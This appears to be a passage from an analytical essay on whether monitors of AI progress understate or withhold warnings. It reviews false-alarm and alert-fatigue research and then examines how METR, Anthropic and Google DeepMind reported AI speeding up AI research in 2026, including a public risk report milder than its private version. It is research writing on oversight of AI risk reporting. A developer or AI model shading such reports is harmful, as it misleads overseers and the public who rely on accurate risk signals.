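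The British confirmation also has limits. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its judgement may not have been fully independent. Whitehouse would not say who had made the discovery, so he vouched for the weakness but not for AI's role in finding it. The claim about AI's role rests on the American announcement and the companies' statement. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which adds some support, although both would gain from seeming to have powerful models. Their decision to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, also adds some support because the move costs money.

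Confirmation also did little to settle how worried people should be. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the price of Bitcoin plunged and apparently mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should change over by the end of 2030. The companies had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, so readers could not tell how much information they were missing.

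Evidence that AI progress is accelerating is usually harder to corroborate than a claim that a cipher has been broken, because no program can test it in a few hours. When a laboratory redacts that evidence, a second evaluator would need access to the same internal data to check it. The second evaluator's agreement would carry more weight if it had examined other alarming claims and publicly disagreed with some of them.

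## Whether false alarms and frequent alerts make people stop responding

A monitor that withholds weak evidence can say that it is protecting its audience. If people stop responding after too many alarms, they will ignore the one that matters, so even a monitor that cares only about preventing harm should sometimes stay quiet. Emergency planners have worried about this for decades. Research on whether false alarms make people less responsive is divided, and most of it concerns bad weather. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023) nevertheless lists it as an established finding that warnings prompt less action over time when many of them prove false.

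People might stop responding for two reasons. In the cry-wolf effect, they respond less because earlier warnings proved false. In warning fatigue, they respond less because they have received so many warnings or because a warning has lasted so long. A forecaster whose warnings all came true could still cause fatigue by warning every day. Better evidence reduces the cry-wolf effect, while sending fewer messages reduces fatigue. Raising the threshold for issuing a warning usually reduces both, which makes them hard to separate in practice.

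### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if false alarms make people ignore warnings, the effect should be visible among people who live with tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for it in the casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher in areas where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

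The effect is large, but the study did not measure whether people took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways a statistical model misses.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of places that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. The calls took place between 2008 and 2010, and each round was finished within a month of the event. People were less likely to have protected themselves where the official false alarm ratio was higher. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. If 70% of residents would otherwise have acted, an 18% drop in the odds would lower that share to about 66%. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

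Residents seemed unaware of the false alarms that were apparently discouraging them from responding. Almost 65% rated false alarms in their area at one or two on a scale of ten, although most areas had an official false alarm ratio above 50%. Their ratings did not predict whether they had acted, and were not related to the official ratio once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors. People who trusted their local weather forecasters gave lower ratings.

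People can react to false alarms without counting them, for instance by copying neighbours who have stopped going to the basement. But the result could also be an accident of where the storms struck. The interviews covered only 17 weather events, each in a different place, so the official false-alarm ratio took at most 17 values, however many people were interviewed. Some of those places had just had a violent tornado and others no tornado at all, and the statistical model did not include storm strength. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about this finding.

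Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed people's perceptions instead. People who thought the National Weather Service often raised false alarms trusted it less, and people who trusted it less were less inclined to respond to a future warning. People who thought it often missed tornadoes also trusted it less. By this account, a forecaster that stays silent to avoid false alarms still loses trust if people think it often misses tornadoes.

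In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no harm from false alarms in a much larger sample. They surveyed 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states and matched their answers to five years of local records. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether the respondent had taken protective action, which is evidence against both the cry-wolf effect and warning fatigue. People who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to have acted.

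### Why the tornado studies disagree

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official record | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where false alarms were common |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impressions | What people said they would do | Weaker response, through lower trust |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official record | What people said they had done | Less protective action |
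| Trainor and colleagues | People's impressions | What people said they had done | No effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Official record | What people said they had done | No effect |
| Lim and colleagues | People's impressions | What people said they had done | More protective action |

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things under the same name. Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both found that an area's official false-alarm record is nearly unrelated to residents' impression of it, so we can learn little about one by studying the other. Studies of casualties can also differ from studies of ordinary behaviour. A tornado kills few of the people it threatens, so if false alarms mainly discouraged people in the flimsiest homes from responding, deaths could rise considerably while the average resident behaved much as before.

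People's impressions of how often warnings are right are also weak evidence of what causes them to act. In the southeastern surveys, people who rated warnings as more accurate were more likely to act, and so were people who thought false alarms were more common. The second pattern could arise without false alarms making anyone take shelter. People who follow the weather closely may notice both the successes and the failures, and also act more often. Some respondents may also choose high numbers on any scale from 0 to 100.

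Chance may explain many of the 100% false alarm ratios in the southeastern study's official records. Lim and colleagues report that the average county ratio was 87–88%, and that about 30% of respondents lived in counties where it was 100%. Suppose a county received only five warnings in five years and each had a 75% chance of being false. All five would be false about 24% of the time, but residents would have no reason to trust warnings less than people in the next county did. Such random variation hides any real effect.

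It isn't clear what should count as a false alarm. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. *False alarms and close calls*, a conceptual model of warning accuracy, argues that such measures misstate the number of real false alarms, and questions whether false alarms reduce response at all. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them spoke of being lied to. A few said that there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. If a funnel cloud passes overhead without touching down, the warning may count as false, but residents who saw the cloud may well trust the next warning more.

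The tornado studies are therefore consistent with a cry-wolf effect but do not establish its size. The strongest result is for casualties, which are the most indirect measure of behaviour, and the survey that measured behaviour in the most places found no such effect.

### Hurricanes

Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, Bertha and then Fran. They found no clear sign that an unnecessary evacuation for Bertha made people less willing to leave for Fran, even though evacuating is much more disruptive than going down to the basement for half an hour and might make people resent a false alarm more. Research on floods has had similar results, and until recently most researchers on natural hazards doubted that the cry-wolf effect mattered much.

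Many people ignore hurricane warnings. LeClerc (2014) notes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that 40% of residents disregarded mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, even though officials had warned them of "certain death". In some low-lying parts of New York, about two thirds disregarded the orders before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. These figures alone cannot show whether earlier false alarms were to blame, because people stay for many reasons, such as the cost of leaving or a belief that their own house is safe.

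### Experiments with known false alarms

Researchers can avoid the differences between places by randomly assigning who receives false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, did this online with 2,000 residents of the United Kingdom. Each participant played ten rounds, each representing a season. In every round they had 500 points, and would lose them all if the weather turned extreme, unless they had bought protection. They saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and then stated the most they would pay for protection.

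For nine seasons, a third of the participants received accurate forecasts, a third received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. None of them knew which kind they had. In the tenth season all the forecasts were accurate, so any differences in behaviour came from the participants' earlier experience.

| Experience in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
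|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed events | 349 | 202 |

False alarms produced a small cry-wolf effect. About a quarter of warnings were false alarms in the accurate group, compared with 58% in the group with many false alarms. The higher rate of false alarms lowered the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. Cohen's d (the difference between groups divided by the typical spread among individuals) was −0.20, which researchers conventionally call small.

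A participant who noticed the pattern would have had good reason to react more strongly. Extreme weather followed about 73% of warnings from an accurate forecaster, but only about 44% of warnings from the one that exaggerated. For someone who cared only about the average number of points, that difference would justify cutting the offer by about 145 points, but participants cut it by 25. They may have thought nine seasons were too few to judge by, or kept believing the stated probability even after it had misled them.

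Missed events affected people at least as much as false alarms. Participants who had experienced many missed events offered 32 points more when there was no warning (d = 0.23), because the lack of a warning no longer reassured them. They also offered 19 points more when there was a warning (d = 0.15). Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected missed events to damage trust in warnings too. They suggest that participants instead concluded that the forecaster always understated the danger.

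Warning fatigue might explain some of these differences. The group with many false alarms received warnings in 83% of seasons, the accurate group in about half, and the group with many missed events in 16%. The fewer warnings people had received, the more they offered after the last one. Either false alarms or warning fatigue could produce this pattern, so −0.20 is best read as the combined effect of more false alarms and more warnings.

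### Fewer alarms, or alarms with a probability

If a monitor believes in the cry-wolf effect, the obvious remedy is to raise its alarm threshold. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) compared that remedy with keeping the threshold unchanged and stating the probability. LeClerc's dissertation describes the experiment in detail.

Students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salt was therefore worth its cost whenever the probability of freezing was above 20%. A computer advised some students to apply salt when that probability was 10% or more, and others when it was at least 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability. The analysis covered 354 students, including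 a comparison group who saw only the temperature forecast.

| Computer recommended salt from a probability of | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 60 nights | 56 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| False alarm ratio | 68% | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Compliance, advice only | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Compliance, advice and probability | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

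A compliance score of 1 means that students who got advice made the recommended choice no more often than students who got none. Compliance was low when the computer recommended salt almost every night, which looks like a cry-wolf effect. But it was just as low when the computer gave the fewest false alarms, because it then missed most of the freezing nights. Students said they trusted the computer with few false alarms at least as much as the others, but they still did not follow its advice.

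Among students who saw only advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or decision quality. With the threshold at 20%, stating the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 (Cohen's d of about 0.6) and lowered the expected cost of the students' decisions from about $1,050 to $991 a night (d = 0.9). On this evidence, a monitor choosing between the two changes should state the probability rather than raise the threshold.

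Lim and colleagues list this experiment among studies that found no false alarm effect, while Hembach-Stunden and colleagues list it among those that found one. Both are partly right, because students who received alarms on 56 of 60 nights did worse than most of the others, but a moderate cut in false alarms did not help. The students with 56 alarms also had much more cause for fatigue than the rest, and their false alarm ratio was only four points higher than that of students with 45, so the number of alarms may have annoyed them more than the errors did.

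Probabilities helped in the British experiment too. Participants offered more for protection as the stated probability rose, whatever their earlier experience, and this effect was mostly larger than that of past false alarms. Participants in the group with many false alarms kept responding to the stated probabilities even though these had often been badly wrong, at 60–85% for seasons in which the true risk was 15–40%. Those who had experienced many missed events paid less attention to the exact figure once they saw a warning, and offered a lot even when the probability was only just above the 60% threshold.

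These results agree with Bolton and Katok's finding that students took a costly precaution more readily when shown a probability than when given only advice.

### When a probability makes a rare danger look small

The case for stating probabilities is weaker for rare and severe events. LeClerc ran another version of the road game in which the temperature might fall to 0°F (−18°C) or below on one night. A special treatment against this cold cost $2,000 and prevented a $12,000 penalty, so it was worth buying if the probability of such cold was about 17% or more. Of the 286 students, some saw that probability, some saw how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, and the rest saw only the temperature forecast. The probability of extreme cold that night varied from student to student.

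| Probability of extreme cold | 10% | 17% | 24% | 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share buying the special treatment** | | | | |
| Saw the probability | 15% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| Saw the temperature forecast only | 28% | 38% | 74% | 83% |
| Saw the odds compared with a typical night | 41% | 65% | 91% | 91% |

At a probability of 31%, when the treatment was clearly worth buying, fewer than a third of the students who saw that number bought it. Students who saw only a forecast of 2°F bought it far more often, presumably because 2°F sounds dangerously cold and 31% sounds unlikely. Students who were told that the odds were 13.5 times greater than usual bought it most often. But comparisons with the usual odds also frightened students unnecessarily. At a probability of 10%, when the treatment was not worth its price, 41% of those who saw the comparison bought it.

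Each student made this decision only once, and each of the 12 combinations in the table had only about two dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference between 18% and 74% is too large to be due to chance.

This matters for the monitor in the running example, whose evidence raises the probability of acceleration from 10% to 31%. Readers may take "31%" to mean "probably not" and do nothing, even if their precautions are worth taking at 5%. The monitor could also accurately report that the odds are now four times what everyone had assumed. LeClerc did not test presenting both figures together, but a reader who sees both at least has the probability needed to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, and can see that the risk has risen.

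### Alarms that people can check

People who can find out whether an alarm is genuine have less reason to ignore it. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested this in four experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. An alarm went off when the system detected a possible fault in a product. The share of genuine alarms ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

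In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. They ended up responding to only about 16% of alarms when 90% were false, but to almost all when at least 70% were genuine. Alarm reliability accounted for about half of the variation in response that other measured factors left unexplained, by far the largest cry-wolf effect in any of these experiments.

Participants responded most readily to alarms in the condition where they heard the most, so warning fatigue cannot explain why those in other conditions ignored more of them. The system caught 80% of faulty products and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. At those rates, it must have sounded about 42 alarms per 100 products in the least reliable condition and about 73 in the most reliable.

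Ignoring the alarms was also sensible, because participants lost as many points for missing a fault as for treating a good product as faulty. An alarm was therefore worth acting on only if it was more likely than not to be genuine. Responding less after false alarms is not always a mistake, and whether it does harm depends on what is at stake.

In the second experiment, participants could take about eight seconds to check the underlying data before deciding, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, nearly everyone checked nearly every alarm, and nobody ignored as many as nine in ten. These participants decided correctly about 98% of the time. When 70% of alarms were genuine, participants decided correctly only 82% of the time, because people who mostly trusted their alarms checked fewer of them.

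Almost doubling the time needed to check an alarm made little difference. But when participants had a third task to do and 90% of alarms were false, they began to ignore many alarms again, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. Manzey and colleagues conclude that access to the underlying data can greatly reduce the cry-wolf effect as long as people have time to use it.

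### How long lost trust lasts

Some models of the cry-wolf effect assume that trust depends on a forecaster's recent performance. In one model, by Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), a community's trust in its flood warnings falls after errors and recovers after successes, and people prepare for floods only if they trust the warnings and still remember what a flood is like. Trust matters more in a community that has built flood defences and seldom floods than in one that floods often. It also matters more as forecasts improve, because people who ignore a good forecast don't benefit from it. Sawada and colleagues conclude that forecasters should consider trust when they set their alarm threshold.

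A simplified example shows why trust recovers slowly when warnings are rare. Suppose trust starts at 80%, and each warning moves it a fifth of the way toward 100% if it proves right or a fifth of the way toward zero if it proves false. Two false alarms lower trust to 51%, and it then takes four correct warnings to bring it back to 80%. That recovery takes four weeks if the forecaster warns every week, but four years if they warn once a year.

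The British experiment suggests that the effect of false alarms may last even longer than this. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth about as much as those in the seventh to ninth. Missed events fit the model better, because recent ones had more effect than early ones. But the whole experiment took about ten minutes, so it is weak evidence about what people forget over several years.

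### Too many messages

Evidence on warning fatigue is easiest to interpret when the messages are true. Baseman and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, studied doctors and other clinicians who received official notices about matters such as outbreaks. For every additional notice a week from local health authorities, the odds that a clinician could recall the content of a particular message fell by about 41%. If half would otherwise have remembered it, one extra notice a week would reduce that share to 37%, and two to 26%. The clinicians had too much to read, and nobody had accused the authorities of false alarms. Forgetting a message differs from refusing to act on it, but someone who has forgotten a warning is unlikely to follow it.

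*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023), the largest study of alert fatigue in an emergency, used mobile phone location data to measure how people moved after air-raid alerts. People moved in response to the alerts, but less so as the war went on. Their response may have prevented 35–45% of the civilian casualties that would otherwise have occurred in the first months. Later, an estimated 8–15% of casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they had at the start.

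An air-raid alert covers a wide area, and most people who hear one are not hit. Some of the decline in response might therefore be a cry-wolf effect, although living with constant danger seems a better explanation than a belief that the alerts were wrong. The estimates also depend on a calculation of what would have happened if nobody had responded, which cannot be observed. Even so, they show that fatigue cost lives but people went on responding. A government that had sent far fewer alerts to keep people attentive would have left many of them without warning of an attack.

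### Whether silence pays for itself

If false alarms make people respond less, a monitor that withholds its weaker warnings will get a better response to the rest, but it will miss the events that the withheld ones would have caught. Staying silent is justified only if the better response outweighs the missed events.

Suppose a monitor issues 100 warnings and 25 are followed by the event, so its false alarm ratio is 75%. If it dropped the 40 weakest warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, it would issue 60 warnings, 21 of them correct, and the ratio would fall to 65%. Based on Trainor and colleagues' estimate for protective action of any kind, this might raise the share of people who respond from 66% to 70%. But people would be less safe overall, because 70% of them would be prepared for 21 events instead of 66% for 25. That is equivalent to everyone being prepared for 14.7 events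 instead of 16.4. The share who respond would have to rise to 78% to break even.

Their estimate for taking shelter is larger and implies that only 59% of people would respond to the full set of warnings, in which case the two policies would protect about the same number. The estimate is uncertain and the example is simple, but silence would protect as many people as warning only if the cry-wolf effect were near the top of the range found in surveys. This comparison leaves out the cost of acting on the 36 extra false alarms, which the C/L threshold already takes into account, and the trust a monitor loses when it misses an event.

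Simmons and Sutter reached a similar conclusion from casualty data. They estimated that the cry-wolf effect of false alarms did about as much harm as shorter warning times, so they thought the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by warning less often to avoid false alarms.

### Warnings about AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who received the same kind of warning many times and soon learned whether it was right. Warnings that AI progress is accelerating are rare, may stay in dispute for years, and matter mainly to governments and companies.

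Because outcomes are slow to settle, a monitor of AI progress will probably not build up a record like a tornado forecaster's. Its audience will judge it by their impression of its record, which can be inaccurate. Residents were wrong about their local false alarm ratio for tornado warnings, even though tornadoes are easy to verify. Critics already accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf, despite having few specific failed predictions to cite. If a monitor withheld doubtful warnings to keep its false alarm ratio low, few readers might therefore notice the improvement.

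AI monitors share the problem of alert fatigue. Most of the notices that made clinicians forget a message came from other senders. Officials who follow AI hear from laboratories, campaigners, forecasters and journalists as well as from evaluators, so one evaluator's silence would hardly reduce the number of warnings they receive, but it would remove one of the better-informed ones.

Governments and large companies are more like the plant operators than like households in a storm, because they employ people who can examine evidence. If that comparison holds, a monitor can do more to prevent a cry-wolf effect by letting readers check its warnings than by issuing fewer. Most readers could not check METR's assessment of Anthropic because of its redactions. Even readers with full access need time, and the experiment with a third task suggests that overworked officials would go back to ignoring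 alarms from sources they considered unreliable.

False alarms also affect organisations differently from populations. When they reduce what people will pay for protection by 8%, a population ends up slightly less protected. But a government deciding whether to impose a precaution will often make the same decision as before. If past false alarms lead it to discount a monitor's estimate from 31% to 28%, it will still act if its threshold is 25%. It will change its decision only if its threshold lies between 28% and 31%, in which case it forgoes the precaution entirely.

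None of these studies measured what happens to the person who gives the warning. The students and householders in them had no power to fire a forecaster. A government can fire the person who warns it, as happened to David Sencer after the swine flu programme of 1976. A monitor of AI progress may therefore be right to fear losing money or access after a false alarm, even if that alarm would do little to stop people from responding to the next one.

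## What the record of AI monitors shows

If AI monitors fear losing money, access or standing, their reports from 2025 and 2026 should show signs of it. Under the theory, each kind of monitor should distort its reports differently, depending on what its audience expects and how many rivals it has.

| Monitor | Likely distortion | Reason | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Understatement | Readers expect ordinary progress, and laboratories control access | Figures closer to expectations than the evidence is |
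| Laboratory's risk team | Understatement | Crossing a safety threshold is costly for the employer | Public statements milder than private ones |
| Government institute | Vagueness | A false alarm would damage its name for impartiality | Findings that give a direction but no size |
| Independent forecaster | Herding or exaggeration | Many rivals use the same public data | Forecasts that bunch together or overshoot |

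The prediction for forecasters is weak because almost any pattern would fit one half of it or the other. The prediction for government institutes has hardly been tested. AISI declined to make forecasts in its 2025 report, as a cautious institute would, but it also published a doubling time for cybersecurity skills, which is more precise than we would expect from an institute trying to stay vague.

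### METR's factor of two

METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Most of the evidence for that figure is secret, but readers can compare the figure with the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

The main public evidence is a benchmark trend on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, so the real uncertainty is wider. METR wrote that 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising, and its team was not unanimous.

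The headline figure is therefore slightly above the benchmark result, and well above the 1.4 that METR got when it included other developers' models. An evaluator biasing its estimate toward ordinary progress probably wouldn't have chosen that figure on this evidence. But Mowshowitz infers that METR has stronger evidence than the benchmark that it could not show. If he is right, even a factor of two could be too low.

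Suppose METR published a speed-up estimate of 2 after giving its evidence and the prior equal weight. How strong the hidden evidence would have to be then depends on what readers expected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while an Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes with a new model) had already implied about 1.7.

| Speed-up readers expected | Evidence behind an honest report of 2 | Evidence behind a shaded report of 2 |
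|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

If readers expected 1.2, shading is hard to believe, because nothing METR published comes near 4.4. If they expected 1.7, shading remains possible, because 2.9 is the top of the range METR got from different ways of analysing the benchmarks. If the evidence was good enough to deserve nine tenths of the weight, honest and shaded reports would be too similar to tell apart.

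Expectations were rising when METR published. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found METR's result surprising, since people inside the laboratories had been saying much the same in public. But METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and publishing a figure that contradicted its earlier view counts somewhat in favour of its honesty.

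Critics have mostly accused METR of the opposite fault. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with a different explanation of the trend in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's doubling, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's may be the same improvement arriving a year later.

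METR's results are compatible with this. It judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration only by October 2026. The lower figure of 1.4 also fits nostalgebraist's account, because a baseline that includes OpenAI's models already contains one doubling. METR offered two other explanations for that figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

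dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and worried that its trend lines framed the data too strongly. A one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted quite well. Yet dprkay accepted that a jump alone did not fit. Both 1.63 and 1.4 are inside METR's stated range of 1.3 to 3, so the critics have a better case against the explanation than against the number.

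On the visible evidence, METR neither shaded its assessment nor clearly exaggerated. This is a single assessment with no settled outcome, so the error test that researchers use on stock analysts cannot be applied. Shading may also become harder to detect. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Noisier evidence deserves less weight, so honest estimates will move closer to the prior and look more like shaded ones.

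### What happened to the number in retelling

Others repeated METR's result in stronger terms. AP's summary line omitted that the result applied only to well-specified tasks. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Linch (2026) wrote in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR attributed "almost all" of it to AI.

Competition for attention would produce this, but so would ordinary compression, since a short primer has no room for every qualification. Linch also argued that the factor of two understates how much AI speeds up research work, which is correct under Cotra's model of how research labour contributes to progress.

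Cotra's essay went further than METR's assessment of Anthropic, but it considered a later date, so the difference need not be a second case. Judging the models Anthropic had on 15 July, METR found it only plausible that the company had crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, was judging the position in November and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Four days after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

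### Two versions of one risk report

To detect a distortion directly, an outsider must compare what the monitor said in public with what it believed in private. METR could make that comparison for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report because it read both the public version and a private one.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

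The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader who considered every value from one to two equally likely would take it to mean about 1.5. It also didn't show how close the estimate was to two. If the indicator had a typical error of 0.3, a reading of 1.97 would leave a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but not as far as "not yet" suggests.

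This is the clearest case of understatement in the record. It resembles the coarse reports in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, which show only which side of a line the evidence falls on. In their model, the line is whatever the audience expected. Here it was the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, which suggests a different motive. To look accurate, Anthropic would have done well to publish its best guess, "roughly two", which would still have seemed right if it were slightly too high or too low. But if the company wanted to avoid the consequences of reaching the threshold, it had a reason to stress that it was still below. Commercial secrecy may also have played a part, although "roughly two" would have revealed little more than "less than two".

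In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model, and its summary counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about risk. It criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

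Both lapses made the situation look safer than the evidence suggested. If each had been equally likely to overstate or understate the risk, both would have understated it a quarter of the time, so the pattern alone proves little. METR was also reviewing arguments that risk was low, and a reviewer of such an argument is more likely to notice evidence that unfairly favours it.

In its response to the February report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, as a reviewer anxious to keep its access might. But it explained that it was relying on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. A reviewer trying to please the company would have had little reason to volunteer that.

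### A threshold met on expectation

In early November Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. METR's assessment came out on 5 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that followed. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

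Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so the second statement complied with it.

The wording was still convenient for Anthropic. By relying on what it expected of future models, the company could acknowledge the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong. Such a claim is also harder to refute today than one about measured progress. But Anthropic raised the alarm early by declaring the threshold met before observing it. Anyone who calls the announcement an understatement has to explain why the company did not wait for better data.

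Fear of blame explains the change of tone at least as well as concern for a reputation for accuracy does. American law makes companies liable to investors for leaving important risks out of a prospectus, so the penalty for a missed event, M, is high there. METR's assessment had also made any silence from Anthropic easier for outsiders to notice. Nobody outside the company knows whether the assessment prompted the second amendment, but the order of events fits the idea that monitors warn sooner when others can notice their silence.

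Investors also give AI companies a reason to talk up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI improve its own successors. He thought the company had played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, the prospectus presented rapid progress as good for business and gave little space to what could go wrong. A monitor writing for shareholders has reason to sound confident about progress and calm about its risks, so "understatement" alone does not describe the distortion.

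### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind gave a reassuring account of its progress, reporting no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the laboratory credited to more computing power and greater investment in the organization.

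In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two accounts differ in the way one would expect from a company that reassures readers worried about safety and impresses readers interested in its products, but both could be true. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping to build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than a loop that runs without people. AI could also be a major factor in progress that isn't speeding up. Suppose good ideas are becoming harder to find, so that without AI the laboratory would now progress at 70% of its old pace. If AI makes up the missing 30%, the index rises at the same rate as before,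 and AI is responsible for 30% of the gains.

The laboratory may also have learned something in the weeks between the two statements. Choosing among these explanations would require the internal index and an estimate of how progress would have gone without AI. No outside evaluator has published a comparison for Google DeepMind like the one METR made for Anthropic, so Google DeepMind's October report is harder to judge than Anthropic's August report.

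### Forecasts that were too low

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

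It is tempting to conclude that forecasters were protecting themselves. But honest forecasts fall short of surprising outcomes too, and AI progress in this period was a surprise. Nor does the number of forecasts help much, because they were nearly all about the same thing. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and coding ability will all be too low together. When n errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, they contain as much information about a general bias as this many independent errors:

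n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent forecasts. Twenty low forecasts would therefore be hardly better evidence of a habit of understatement than one.

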